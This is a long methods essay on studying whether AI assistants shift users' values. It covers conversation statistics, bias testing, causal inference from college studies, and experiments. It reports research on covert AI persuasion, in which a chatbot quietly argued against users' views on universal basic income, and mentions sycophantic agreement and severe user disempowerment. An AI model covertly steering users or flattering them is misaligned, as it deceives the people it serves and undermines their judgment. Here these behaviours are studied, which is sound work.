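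The figures for Claude depend heavily on the definition used. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, and *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* uses data Anthropic released for April and May 2026. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds figures for Election Day.

| US conversations with Claude | Share |
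|---|---|
| Touch on politics, public policy or social issues (one week, reported on October 14) | 5.75% |
| Specifically about elections or voting (same week) | 0.51% |
| Mainly about politics and public records (April and May) | about 0.5% |
| Touch on politics, broadly defined (Election Day) | about 10% |
| Specifically about elections or voting (Election Day) | more than 5% |

The share of conversations that count as political is more than ten times as large when researchers include every conversation that touches on politics, rather than only those mainly about it. The date also matters. The share about elections was about ten times higher on Election Day than in the earlier week. In eight states that held primaries in May, the share about politics rose from about 0.4% in April to 0.5% in May, while it barely changed in 22 states that voted later. Researchers who sample one week a year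 could therefore badly misjudge a person's exposure.

Anthropic found that requests about whom or what to vote for made up only about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude. According to a later Anthropic post, these requests were much more common for contests that get little publicity, such as judicial races and ballot measures. An assistant may have the most room to influence people in these contests, because voters often know little about them beforehand.

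None of these figures measures value-laden conversation. The 5.75% includes people looking for a government service, which may involve no values, and presumably leaves out many who ask whether to forgive a friend. Work also raises moral questions. In the outside-researcher pilot, a Stanford group found that over half of Claude conversations involved handing over work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations for the potential for severe disempowerment, in which the AI shapes a user's beliefs, values or actions so extensively that it fundamentally compromises the user's judgment. The rate varied with the subject, from about one conversation in 10,000 to about one in 1,000. These cases most often involved people who repeatedly sought guidance on personal, emotionally charged decisions.

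### Testing which way a model leans

Counting value-laden conversations does not show which values the replies favoured. Researchers have often tested this by giving models political questionnaires, but users usually ask an assistant to write or explain something and rarely ask for its position on a scale. A model may answer an abstract left–right questionnaire neutrally and still use tough-on-crime language when writing about gangs. It may also agree to draft a policy memo on an issue but refuse to write a persuasive post about it.

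Before Sweden's September 2026 election, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*) took 107 policy propositions, such as introducing an aviation tax, from three online guides that match voters with parties. They combined each proposition with 77 writing tasks based on real user requests, such as an essay or a short blog post, and worded every prompt in neutral, positive and negative versions. This produced 24,717 prompts per model (107 × 77 × 3) and 148,302 responses from six models.

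Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles. ChatGPT more often wrote neutral or ambivalent text, and Grok differed most from the others, on topics such as migration, crime and gender. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but after correction for multiple comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. The stance depended on the issue and the task, so labelling a whole model "left-leaning" would lose most of the information. A study of users should record the lean on each issue.

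The same method could work for values. Researchers could write dilemmas in which two of Schwartz's broader values conflict, such as whether to take a job abroad or stay near an ageing parent. They could put each dilemma into many ordinary requests, such as asking for a letter to a brother, a list of pros and cons, or blunt advice. If 40 of 77 replies to neutral wordings favour staying, 12 favour going and 25 are balanced, the lean towards staying is (40 − 12) / 77, or 0.36 on a scale from −1 to 1. Researchers should count refusals separately, because a refusal is not a balanced answer.

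The positive and negative wordings show whether a model's lean depends on what the user wants. A model that favours staying when the user wants to stay and going when the user wants to go has no single lean, which is common among assistants that tend to agree with their users. For such a model, researchers can learn what each person heard only from the real conversations.

### What to log with each conversation

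A lean measured in a test applies to one version of a model under one set of conditions. Bruinsma and colleagues list dated identifiers for most of the models they tested, which lets other researchers see which versions produced the results. A product name such as "ChatGPT" would not identify the version, since it covers a series of models.

Suppose that over a year a participant has 80 value-laden conversations with one version of the assistant, which leans 0.3 toward tradition, and then 120 with its successor, which leans 0.1 away from it. Her average exposure is (80 × 0.3 − 120 × 0.1) / 200 = 0.06 toward tradition. A researcher who tested only the version in use at the end of the year would record −0.1 and conclude that the assistant had moved her away from tradition.

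Memory settings matter because a test account with an empty memory will not reproduce the answers that a personalised assistant gives. Answers can also change with *system instructions*, which are text that the company, or a business that builds a product on its model, places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. For example, an employer could instruct the AI assistant its staff use to avoid political topics.

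For every conversation, a study should log the date, the product, the exact model version, whether memory was on, and any system instructions it can obtain. At least once per wave, it should also save the contents of the memory and any standing instructions the user had written. If a donated history lacks the model version, the date can narrow it down. Researchers should run the same set of test prompts on each major assistant every month and keep the full replies, because companies retire old models and outsiders can't test them after that.

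### Building an exposure score

The simplest score estimates how many conversations in a year lean toward a particular value:

conversations per week × share that are value-laden × share of those that lean that way × 52

A user who has 70 conversations a week, 5.75% of them value-laden, has about 4 value-laden conversations a week. If one in ten of those leans toward tradition, for example, that makes 0.4 a week, or about 21 a year.

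Only the 5.75% comes from data, and it is the share of conversations about politics, policy and social issues among all US users of Claude.ai. Applying it to one person's value-laden conversations is an assumption. The 70 conversations a week and the one in ten that lean are also assumptions. Replacing 5.75% with 0.5%, the share of conversations mainly about politics, cuts the result from 21 conversations a year to fewer than two. A real study should replace all three inputs with counts from each participant's own record.

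Researchers can score the assistant's replies in each value-laden conversation from −1 (against the value) through 0 (balanced) to 1 (in favour), then record both the number of conversations and their average score. Multiplying the two into a single total would hide the difference between many nearly balanced conversations and a few strongly one-sided ones. For example, a user with 200 conversations that average 0.1 has a total of 20, close to the total of 16 for a user with 20 conversations that average 0.8. The study also needs the average, converted to the scale of the values questionnaire, to test whether users move toward the assistant's position.

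No one can read several years of conversations from thousands of people, so a language model has to do most of the scoring, and its errors matter more when the target is rare. In Zu's check against 3,000 messages coded by humans, automated labeling identified 92% of the political messages, but 23% of the messages labeled political were not. The automated and human labels agreed on what the user wanted only 64% of the time, and the direction of a value may be at least as hard to judge.

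If 4 replies in 100 are value-laden, and a model finds 92% of them but also wrongly marks 2% of the other 96, it marks about 3.7 replies correctly and 1.9 wrongly, so about a third of the apparent exposure is false. Heavy users with no value-laden conversations would still get scores above zero. Human coders should therefore code a random sample of the study's own conversations, without knowing whose they are or how that person's values changed, and researchers should use the resulting error rates to correct the scores.

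### Linking surveys to a company's logs

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) matches survey answers to usage data. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026), the company surveyed 2,192 users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September. Participants rated their life satisfaction, how capable they felt, their self-knowledge and their relationships.

On Claude.ai, active minutes, active days, number of conversations and time since joining had almost no relationship to any of the four ratings. People who said they used AI deliberately instead of out of habit gave higher ratings on all four, with correlations from 0.17 for life satisfaction to 0.36 for self-knowledge. This fits the view that hours are a poor measure, but the comparison is not quite fair because the amounts of use came from logs, while deliberate use and wellbeing both came from the same person's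 survey answers. People inclined to describe themselves favourably would score high on both, which would raise the correlation even if deliberate use did them no good.

Only 28% of the first group answered the second wave six months later, and they may differ from those who didn't. On average, participants' sense of their own capability fell by 0.09 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.27 among those aged 18 to 24. Anthropic found that rising use of Claude did not explain the decline, and noted that many young people start school or a new job in September. Everyone in the study used Claude, so there was no comparison group to show whether young people who didn't use it felt the same.

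Anthropic says the study cannot show whether AI use affects wellbeing, wellbeing affects AI use, or something else drives both. The company also wrote its own survey questions, although Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, said validated measures would have been fairly easy to use. A study of values could use Schwartz's questionnaires, which are already validated. It could keep the same method of linking survey answers to logs, and add a comparison group and scores for what Claude said.

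### Privacy and control of the records

Chat histories can reveal a person's health, faith, politics and debts, and they often describe relatives and colleagues who never agreed to take part. Companies have dealt with this mainly by having software analyze the conversations and releasing only summaries. In the analysis of nearly 40 million interactions, OpenAI used automated classifiers that returned labels and kept no conversation content.

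Many such summaries are useless for a panel study because they combine data from many people. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reports that Anthropic's researchers examined clusters of conversations from multiple users and did not follow individuals over time, which made emotional dependency hard to study. Changes in values are hard to study with such data for the same reason.

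The 2026 pilot gave outsiders more access to a company's data than usual. Groups from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR designed their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations. Under the contract, Anthropic could review the results for user privacy, confidential information, accuracy and material that could help people misuse Claude, but the groups were free to publish inconvenient findings. Imperial College London audited the privacy protections. The researchers saw only categories and percentages, not the conversations themselves, so they could not easily catch errors in the labels. Anthropic found the process slow and expensive. The pilot also excluded customers on Team and Enterprise plans and those who use Claude through its API, according to an appendix by Anthropic, so a similar arrangement would miss much of people's use at work.

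A values study would need individual records, but the company wouldn't have to hand over any conversation text. Participants could consent to having their records linked to their survey answers, and the company could run a scoring program written by the researchers on their conversations. The researchers would receive each person's monthly counts and average scores under a random code. They would then match the codes to the survey answers, which the company would never see.

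This still relies on the company to run the program as agreed and keep running it for years, even if early results are embarrassing. Some participants should therefore also donate their full histories, so that researchers can score the same conversations themselves and compare the results. To protect privacy, the scoring program could run on the participant's computer and send back only the scores. Donation also lets the study continue if the company withdraws, and it can cover people who use several assistants, whose records no single company holds.

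## Separating self-selection from influence in panel data

Self-selection could produce the same differences between users and non-users as influence would, so even a complete record of what assistants said to people would not show that the assistants changed them. Researchers who study college face the same problem and have tried several solutions. Their estimates of college's effect have often, but not always, shrunk as the methods improved.

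### Comparing graduates with people like them

The simplest method compares college graduates with non-graduates and attributes the whole difference to college. Weighting improves on this by counting the non-graduates who most resemble graduates more heavily. *Gender differential effect of college on political orientation* (Edelmann and Vaisey, 2023) applies weighting to 35,690 respondents to the General Social Survey between 1974 and 2018. It compares people with a bachelor's or master's degree to high-school graduates who never went to college.

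The study first estimated each person's probability of getting a degree, *p*, from background characteristics such as parents' education, father's occupation, and the religion and kind of place the person grew up in. Each non-graduate then received a weight of *p* / (1 − *p*). A non-graduate with an 80% chance of getting a degree received a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, while one with a 20% chance received 0.25. After weighting, the graduates and non-graduates had very similar backgrounds.

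Among men who did not call themselves moderate, graduates were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely than non-graduates to be liberal, but weighting removed almost all of that gap. The gap remained among women and was much larger for those born between about 1910 and 1960 than for later generations. Graduates of both sexes were less likely to be moderates, by about 12 points for people born between the early 1930s and the early 1970s. Vaisey told Higher Ed Dive that if college was ever dramatically liberalizing, it was in the past and especially for women.

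Weighting can only balance characteristics researchers have measured, and Edelmann and Vaisey had no record of anyone's politics before college. Two boys with the same religion, region and parental education may already disagree about politics at 17. If the more liberal one is more likely to enrol, weighting does not remove that difference.

### Comparing siblings

Siblings share much that a questionnaire misses, such as what their parents talked about at dinner. *Does College Influence Sociopolitical Attitudes?* (Campbell and Horowitz, 2016) compares siblings in the Study of American Families, a 1994 survey that interviewed brothers and sisters of General Social Survey respondents. The comparison relies on pairs in which one sibling has a degree and the other does not.

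Scott (2022) reports in *Does university make you more liberal?* that the graduates in Campbell and Horowitz's study were significantly more supportive of civil liberties and gender equality than their siblings. However, Edelmann and Vaisey cite the same study as finding no effect on political identity. College may therefore have changed some of the graduates' attitudes without changing their political identity.

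*The Effects of Education on Beliefs about Racial Inequality* (Wodtke, 2018) examined how white Americans explained black Americans' worse jobs, incomes and housing. In ordinary comparisons of 25,568 survey respondents, the more educated were more likely to blame discrimination or unequal schooling than a lack of motivation or ability. Wodtke then compared 997 pairs of siblings from the survey Campbell and Horowitz had used, and separately followed 1,076 young adults over four years. Both analyses suggested that the ordinary comparisons had exaggerated education's effects, and that the remaining effects might be superficial rather than changes in genuine belief.

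Sibling comparisons do not account for why one sister went to college and the other did not. If the sister who went was already more rebellious, that may explain both her degree and her views. Siblings also talk to each other. If a student brings home new opinions and her brother adopts them, the difference between them shrinks, and the study underestimates the effect of college. The same could happen in a household where one person uses an assistant and passes on its advice.

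### Comparing people with their earlier selves

Scott followed individuals instead, using the 1970 British Cohort Study, which has tracked people born in Britain during one week of April 1970. Participants answered questions about their political values at ages 16, 26, 30 and 42 (the survey at 26 left out racial prejudice). Scott's main statistical model is

value = person's own level + average for that age + β × has a degree + error

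The model estimates a separate level for each person (an *individual fixed effect*). This removes the influence of anything about a person that stays constant and always has the same effect, even if nobody measured it. The coefficient β is then the extra change among people who got a degree. Suppose average authoritarianism falls by 0.5 SD between 16 and 26 among graduates and by 0.2 SD among non-graduates. The estimated effect of a degree is −0.3 SD, however far apart the groups were at 16.

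That is also about the size of the effect Scott found on authoritarianism, meaning support for social order over individual liberty. Racial prejudice fell by about 0.15 SD. Economic views moved to the right by just over 0.15 SD among the 1,520 people with complete data, and by about 0.35 SD when Scott statistically filled in missing answers for 15,874 people. Scott suggests that the larger estimate may correct for disadvantaged non-graduates dropping out of the study.

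Fixed effects cannot remove influences that change over time, or lasting traits whose effects grow. An ambitious 16-year-old may be no more right-wing than her classmates but become more right-wing than them as she begins to earn more, whether or not she gets a degree. Ten years also passed between the first two measurements, so Scott's estimates include the effects of the jobs, moves and marriages that followed university. The estimates also depend on the comparison group, since the effects on prejudice and economic views were weaker when Scott left out non-graduates without good school qualifications.

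Another difficulty is that the method compares people with themselves, so only those whose use of assistants changes during the study contribute to the estimate of β. Someone who talks with an assistant every day from the first wave to the last contributes nothing to it, although that person may have the most exposure.

### Lord's paradox

Researchers can also compare later answers while adjusting for the first ones, instead of comparing changes. The two analyses can give different results from the same data. The psychologist Frederick Lord described this puzzle in 1967 with an invented example, which *Lord's 'paradox' explained* (Tennant, Tomova and colleagues, 2023) examines in detail. Male students weigh more than female students in September, and by June neither group's average has changed. One statistician concludes that sex had no effect on weight gain. Another compares men and women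 who weighed the same in September, finds that the men are heavier in June, and concludes that men gained more.

Now suppose that assistant users start 0.30 SD above non-users on independence, and neither group's average changes over two years. Comparing changes gives

later gap − first gap = 0.30 − 0.30 = 0

To adjust for the first answer, researchers need to know how strongly it predicts the later one. If people in the same group who start 1 SD apart end up 0.7 SD apart on average, the slope is 0.7, and the estimated effect is

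later gap − slope × first gap = 0.30 − 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.09

Which answer is right depends on what would have happened to the gap if nobody had used an assistant between the two waves.

If users value independence more because of how they grew up, the gap would have stayed at 0.30. In that case, comparing changes gives the right answer, and the 0.09 is an artefact. Suppose the non-users' average is 0 and the users' is 0.30, and a user and a non-user both score 0.15 at first. The user is below her group's average and should move up, to 0.195. The non-user is above his and should move down, to 0.105. Two years later they should be 0.09 apart, although nobody influenced either of them.

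People may instead start using an assistant when they feel unusually independent, perhaps after a quarrel with their boss. That feeling would normally fade, and with a slope of 0.7 the gap would shrink from 0.30 to 0.21. If it is still 0.30 two years later, the right estimate of the assistant's influence is the difference of 0.09, which comparing changes would miss because the gap hasn't changed.

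Comparing changes relies on *parallel trends*, the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the exposure. Adjustment relies on *ignorability*, the assumption that users and non-users with the same first answer would have given similar later answers without the exposure. Ding and Li (2019), in *A bracketing relationship between difference-in-differences and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment*, prove that the true effect lies between the two estimates if either assumption holds. The proof also requires a slope below 1 and one group that starts higher across the whole range of scores. Researchers can check both conditions. In the example, the true effect would be between 0 and 0.09. If neither assumption holds, it could be outside that range.

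Researchers disagree about whether to compare changes or adjust for the first answer. Tennant and colleagues argued in *Analyses of 'change scores' do not estimate causal effects in observational data* (2019) that comparing changes generally gives no meaningful causal estimate unless researchers assign the exposure at random. Other statisticians consider comparing changes less biased when the groups already differed. Adjusting for the first answer assumes that researchers measured it without error. Tennant and colleagues simulated data like Lord's in which the true effect was 6.0 kg. Comparing changes gave 0.0 kg, adjusting for a single imprecise measurement of starting weight gave 7.8 kg, and adjusting for the average of two gave 7.0 kg. Because they built the simulation so that sex continued to affect weight during the year, it shows how badly comparing changes can fail in that situation,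 but not how often the situation occurs in real studies.

Measurement error affects the assistant example in the same way. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, a slope of 0.7 between the answers corresponds to a slope of about 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875 between people's true values. Using the corrected slope reduces the estimate from 0.09 to about 0.04. Averaging two questionnaires from the start of the study instead would reduce it from 0.09 to about 0.07. Correcting for measurement error is appropriate if people adopt assistants because of their lasting values, but not if they adopt them because of a passing state that the questionnaire picked up.

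Neither analysis can detect influence that took place before the first wave. If assistants raised users' scores by 0.30 SD in 2024 and the effect lasted, a study that began in 2027 would find a gap of 0.30 SD between users and non-users, but no change during the study. Researchers would be wrong to conclude from this that assistants had not changed their users. This mistake could be common because so many people already use assistants.

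### Comparing students in different fields

*Changing Minds* (Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer, 2025), a recent conference paper, applies several of these methods to surveys of about 300,000 students at 477 American colleges. The students gave their political identity on a five-point scale at entry and again at graduation. By graduation, they were on average about seven percentage points more likely to call themselves liberal or far left. The researchers wanted to know how much of the variation between fields came from what students studied, and how much from the kind of student each field attracts.

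The table shows how much the likelihood of identifying as liberal or far left changed for students in two groups of fields, compared with natural science students. The middle column gives the difference in raw changes, and the last column gives the researchers' adjusted estimates.

| Field | Comparing changes | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | about 2.5 points more likely | about 4 points more likely |
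| Economics and business | about 6 points less likely | about 6 points less likely |

With better controls, the differences grew from 2.5 to 4 points. Lord's paradox may explain part of this increase, because the fields that move students left also tend to attract students who are already on the left. When a group starts higher and also rises more, adjusting for the first answer gives a larger estimate than comparing changes. But the adjustment included other controls, which may also have contributed. The adjusted effects were about 0.09 SD to the left for social sciences and humanities and 0.14 SD to the right for economics and business.

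The extra controls address two weaknesses of relying on the first answer alone. Two students who both choose "liberal" on a five-point scale can still differ considerably, so Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer also adjusted for answers on policies such as abortion and taxation. Students' views may also be changing in different directions when they arrive, so the researchers adjusted for life goals and intended field of study, since someone who plans to major in sociology may already be moving left.

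They then used *sensitivity analysis* to estimate how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to overturn their results. A cause that predicted students' final political identity as well as their first answer did could reverse the results only if it were orders of magnitude better than that answer at predicting their choice of field. A single overlooked trait is therefore an unlikely explanation.

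In a simple model, the bias from an unmeasured trait is its effect on the outcome multiplied by the difference in that trait between users and non-users of AI assistants. Suppose the adjusted difference in independence is 0.06 SD, and distrust of authority might explain it. If one SD of distrust raises independence by 0.15 SD, users and non-users would have to differ in distrust by 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.4 SD after adjustment. That is implausible if none of the measured traits differs by more than 0.1 SD after adjustment. But if the adjusted difference in independence were only 0.01 SD, a difference of about 0.07 SD in distrust would be enough to explain all of it, so small effects are hard to defend even in very large samples.

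Sensitivity analysis cannot show whether the suspected trait exists. It also relies on a comparison with measured traits, which could mislead if the study did not measure the most important one.

Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer also studied colleges that suddenly expanded their business and economics programmes, often for outside reasons such as a donation. The expansions raised enrolment in these fields by about four percentage points, mainly by drawing students from other social sciences, and moved students' political identity about 0.05 SD to the right. This shift is in the same direction as the main results but larger than they imply. Under the main estimates, each student who switched should have moved about 0.23 SD (0.09 + 0.14), so four such students in every hundred would shift the average by only about 0.01 SD. The researchers say the figures are not directly comparable, because an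 expansion may also change students' experiences outside their major.

### Why the college studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Scott found that graduates became less authoritarian but more right-wing on economics. On a single left–right scale, these changes could largely cancel out, which would fit Campbell and Horowitz's finding that college affected some social attitudes but not political identity.

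Edelmann and Vaisey's measure, the share of liberals among people who take a side, can also stay the same when more people become liberal. Imagine 100 students, of whom 30 are liberal, 20 conservative and 50 moderate. If six moderates become liberal and four become conservative, the number of liberals rises from 30 to 36, but they are still 60% of those who take a side. This could explain how college made men less moderate without making them more liberal by that measure. But it can't fully explain why the study's results differ from Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer's data, in which the share of conservatives fell by about three points during college.

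Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer compared students with other students, so their estimates for each field leave out any effect common to all fields. They also note that the political identity of young adults outside college is roughly stable between 18 and 30, with a slight move to the right. This makes age alone a less likely explanation for the seven-point shift among students as a whole, but self-selection could still explain it.

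Dates and countries matter too. Edelmann and Vaisey's respondents were born between 1900 and 1989, and the effect on women changed greatly over that period. Scott studied a single British generation, and Campbell and Horowitz's data come from 1994. Wodtke and Scott both compared individuals with their earlier selves, but Wodtke concluded that the effects on racial beliefs might be superficial, while Scott found a moderate fall in prejudice. Wodtke followed about a thousand people for four years and used single questions. Scott used scales with several questions and followed people from age 16 to 42, which made gradual change easier to detect but also exposed the results to more outside influences.

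The evidence is best for effects on particular social and economic views, and weaker for a general shift in political identity caused by college.

### Who adopts assistants, and who uses them every day

To adjust for self-selection, researchers need to know what leads people to use assistants, and the usual background characteristics explain little of it. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), chatbot use had a correlation of 0.087 with education, so education accounted for less than 1% of the variation in use. Gender and income were not significantly related to use. Weighting users and non-users by these characteristics, as Edelmann and Vaisey did with family background, would probably leave most of the differences between the two groups in place.

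Personality and values are more worrying, because they are close to what the study is meant to explain. *Prevalence and predictors of artificial intelligence chatbots use for caregiving* cites a representative American survey in which chatbot users tended to be more open to new experiences, but less conscientious and less agreeable. *An Analysis of Students' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* found that students who valued autonomy, professional recognition and challenge tended to be more open to ChatGPT. In Schwartz's terms, these students probably score high on openness to change and self-enhancement. Researchers who surveyed them only after they had become heavy users could easily attribute those values to the assistant.

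Not everyone who adopts an assistant goes on to use it daily, and the share who do varies by age. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, about 47% of chatbot users under 30 used them daily, compared with 56% of users aged 30 to 49, 45% of those aged 50 to 64 and 30% of those 65 and older. Jobs may explain why the share is highest among people in their thirties and forties.

Occasional users can therefore serve as a second comparison group. In Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026), 25% of adults used chatbots, but less than daily, which is about the same share as daily users. Comparing these two groups removes differences between people who accept the technology and people who refuse it, such as strong worries about privacy, but not the reasons some users rely on it more than others. If daily users change more than both occasional users and non-users,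 refusing the technology is not the whole explanation.

### When changing values alter use

People's values can also change first and then alter how much they use AI. Suppose a woman gradually leaves a strict church. She no longer wants to ask her pastor about her marriage, so she asks her assistant instead. Over two years, her attachment to tradition weakens and she uses the assistant more. Comparing her with her earlier self would not separate self-selection from influence, because both her values and her use changed, and two waves of data would not show which changed first.

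A *cross-lagged* model uses several waves to examine both directions at once:

tradition now = a × tradition before + b × exposure before

exposure now = c × exposure before + d × tradition before

The coefficient b shows whether exposure predicts later changes in tradition, and d shows whether tradition predicts later changes in exposure. In the woman's case, d should be negative and b close to zero.

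Older versions of the model used people's raw scores, so lasting differences between people could look like influence, for the same reason that adjusting for the first answer produced the artefact of 0.09. Newer versions separate each person's usual level from temporary departures from it and analyse only the departures. They can show whether someone whose exposure was higher than usual in one wave was less traditional than usual in the next.

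Separating self-selection from influence by comparing people with their own usual levels requires at least three waves of data. Even then, the comparison cannot remove the effect of a third cause that changes over time, such as a divorce that affects exposure to AI at once and values a year later. The interval between waves also matters, because a study with waves four months apart may find no effect if values take three years to respond. People whose exposure never varies contribute little, and a slow change that lasts for the whole study may be hard to distinguish from a person's usual level.

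*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), a year-long study published in *Psychological Science*, examined both directions. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 adults took part, half of them from the United Kingdom and the rest from the United States, Canada and Australia. They answered up to four surveys, four months apart, and 979 completed all four. In each wave, between 26% and 30% said they had used chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

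The result depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use felt more isolated later. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

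In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says that social connection is more stable than isolation, so chatbot use is less likely to change it within months. That is plausible, but the analyses were exploratory, and the link from chatbot use to isolation could also be a chance result that appeared on only one of the two measures. The path from loneliness to chatbot use is better supported because it appeared on both.

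Hedrih also reports that major life events, such as a breakup or a move, did not predict more social chatbot use afterwards. This is weak evidence against the idea that people commonly turn to assistants because of such events, although the survey may have included too few events of any one kind to tell.

*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months and distinguished seven uses of ChatGPT, such as conversation, seeking advice and translation. At a single point in time, people who used it more to ask questions or seek advice were lonelier and, through that loneliness, had lower well-being. Changes in these uses over the six months did not show the same pattern. The researchers suggest that the effects may be short-lived, but self-selection explains the results at least as well. Lonely people may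 ask ChatGPT for advice more often without becoming lonelier.

Programming was the only use that the study linked to falling well-being over time, and loneliness did not explain the link. Because the study tested seven uses, one such result could be due to chance. It could also reflect something else that changed at the same time, such as a stressful project that required more programming.

Folk and Dunn measured loneliness, and the Japanese study measured well-being and loneliness, but neither measured values. Well-being and loneliness can change much faster than values do. The studies' designs are useful models, but their findings are not evidence about whether assistants change what people value. If a stable sense of social connection showed no significant effect within a year, a study of values will probably need to run longer.

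### Following people from before they start

An *event study* follows people from before they adopt an assistant until well afterwards. Researchers line up the data by each person's starting date and compare adopters with people who have not yet started. The survey waves before adoption show whether the two groups' values were already diverging, which a single earlier measurement cannot show.

The next table gives three invented histories of the gap in independence between the two groups, in SD. In all three, the gap is 0.30 just before adoption.

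| A year before adoption | Just before | A year after | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.36 | The assistant's influence, or something else that began at the same time |
| 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.36 | A drift that had already started |
| 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.21 | A passing state that led people to adopt |

A study that began just before adoption could not distinguish the first two histories and would estimate an effect of 0.06 SD for both. In the third, comparing changes would suggest that the assistant had lowered independence by 0.09 SD, when people had only returned to their usual level. Two waves of data before adoption therefore also help researchers decide which analysis to trust in Lord's paradox. Comparing changes is more credible if the gap was stable before adoption, but if it had just widened, it may be better to adjust for the first answer, or ideally for both earlier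 answers.

The comparison group should be people who have not yet started using the assistant, not people who started earlier, because early adopters may still be changing in response to their use. If the assistant raises independence by 0.05 SD a year in both early and new adopters, comparing the two groups would give an estimated effect of zero.

HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study with a related design. Researchers at Aalto University compared Reddit posts by users of Replika, a companion chatbot, with posts by similar people over time. Replika users wrote increasingly about relationships, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of the comparison groups. Like the loneliness studies, this one measured well-being. Posts could also provide evidence of what people valued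 before they adopted an assistant, if they wrote about it publicly.

Event studies cannot separate the effect of adoption from the effects of whatever else happened around the same time. The researchers at Aalto also interviewed 18 active users of AI companions, who often described turning to them during loneliness, grief or the end of a relationship. Any of these could change a person's values on its own. Folk and Dunn found no such pattern with life events in their much larger sample, but their participants reported on social use of chatbots in general. People who form a bond with a companion may start for different reasons.

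The method also needs people who have not started yet, and few of them remain. Researchers could instead recruit occasional users, who are much more numerous, and treat the move to daily use as the event. Chat histories can show exactly when each person's exposure rose. The study would then estimate the effect of heavier exposure on people who already had some, which may be smaller than the effect of starting from nothing. Researchers should also ask participants why their use increased. Someone whose employer introduced an assistant for the whole office had less choice than someone who began asking it for advice after a breakup, so a change in the office worker's values is easier to attribute to the assistant.

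## Experiments that change or remove the assistant

If researchers randomly assign who gets an assistant, or what it says, self-selection cannot bias the comparison, even through unmeasured traits. Researchers can randomize three things, each of which helps them answer a different question.

| What researchers randomise | Question it answers | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|
| Having an assistant | Does starting to use one change people's values? | Non-users who are willing to start |
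| What the assistant says | Do different answers lead to different values? | Anyone who uses an assistant |
| Stopping its use | What does continued use do to people who already have the habit? | Users who are willing to go without |

A trial in which non-users start talking with an assistant every day would answer the question most people have in mind, which is whether doing so changes their values. But few non-users expect to start soon, and someone who starts because a researcher pays them may never ask the assistant about anything personal.

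Current users are much easier to find, and researchers can give them different versions of an assistant, but such a trial detects only differences between the versions' effects. Suppose every assistant makes people value independence more, by 0.10 SD, because they stop asking relatives for help, and one version also favours tradition in its answers. A trial comparing this version with a neutral one could detect the effect on tradition, but would miss the effect on independence because it would be the same in both groups.

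A trial in which people stop using the assistant can detect effects common to all its versions, but only if those effects fade during the weeks without it or would have kept growing had people continued to use it.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

The trial closest to ordinary use randomised what the assistant said. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested whether a chatbot that people were using for their own purposes could change their minds about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

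The researchers built a chatbot platform that resembled commercial ones, with web search, voice and a choice of two models, and emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 enrolled. People who already used an assistant could import a summary of their preferences. For four weeks the researchers paid participants to do tasks such as planning a trip, so that they would be used to the chatbot before it presented arguments. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three arms.

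In the covert arm (1,422 people), the chatbot argued against each person's existing view of UBI. It did so briefly, and only when a conversation about jobs, taxes or a similar subject gave it a natural opening. For people with no view either way, the researchers also chose the direction at random. The control arm (1,106 people) used the same chatbot without the added instructions. So did the overt arm (632 people), but they had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI as part of the final survey. During the eight weeks, the researchers paid everyone $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

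The final survey asked three questions about universal basic income twice, before and after a built-in chat. The control and overt arms had received the same treatment until that chat, so the researchers combined them and compared them with the covert arm. They then used the second set of answers to compare the overt arm with the control arm, whose chat was about autumn. In each arm, 81% of people completed the survey.

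| Shift toward the side the chatbot argued | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| In SD (95% confidence interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| In points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect is only just distinguishable from zero, and on the single question about $1,500 a month it isn't distinguishable from zero. Weekly surveys showed no significant effect in any of the eight weeks.

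One reason is that the chatbot had few chances to argue about UBI. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert arm to see at least one mention of UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They then changed the platform for all three arms by adding suggestions for conversations about money and putting an economics story in a daily news digest. Exposure rose to 60% by the end. At the earlier pace, reaching that level would have taken another 11 weeks. Even with the changes, the chatbot raised UBI in only about 3.4% of the covert arm's conversations.

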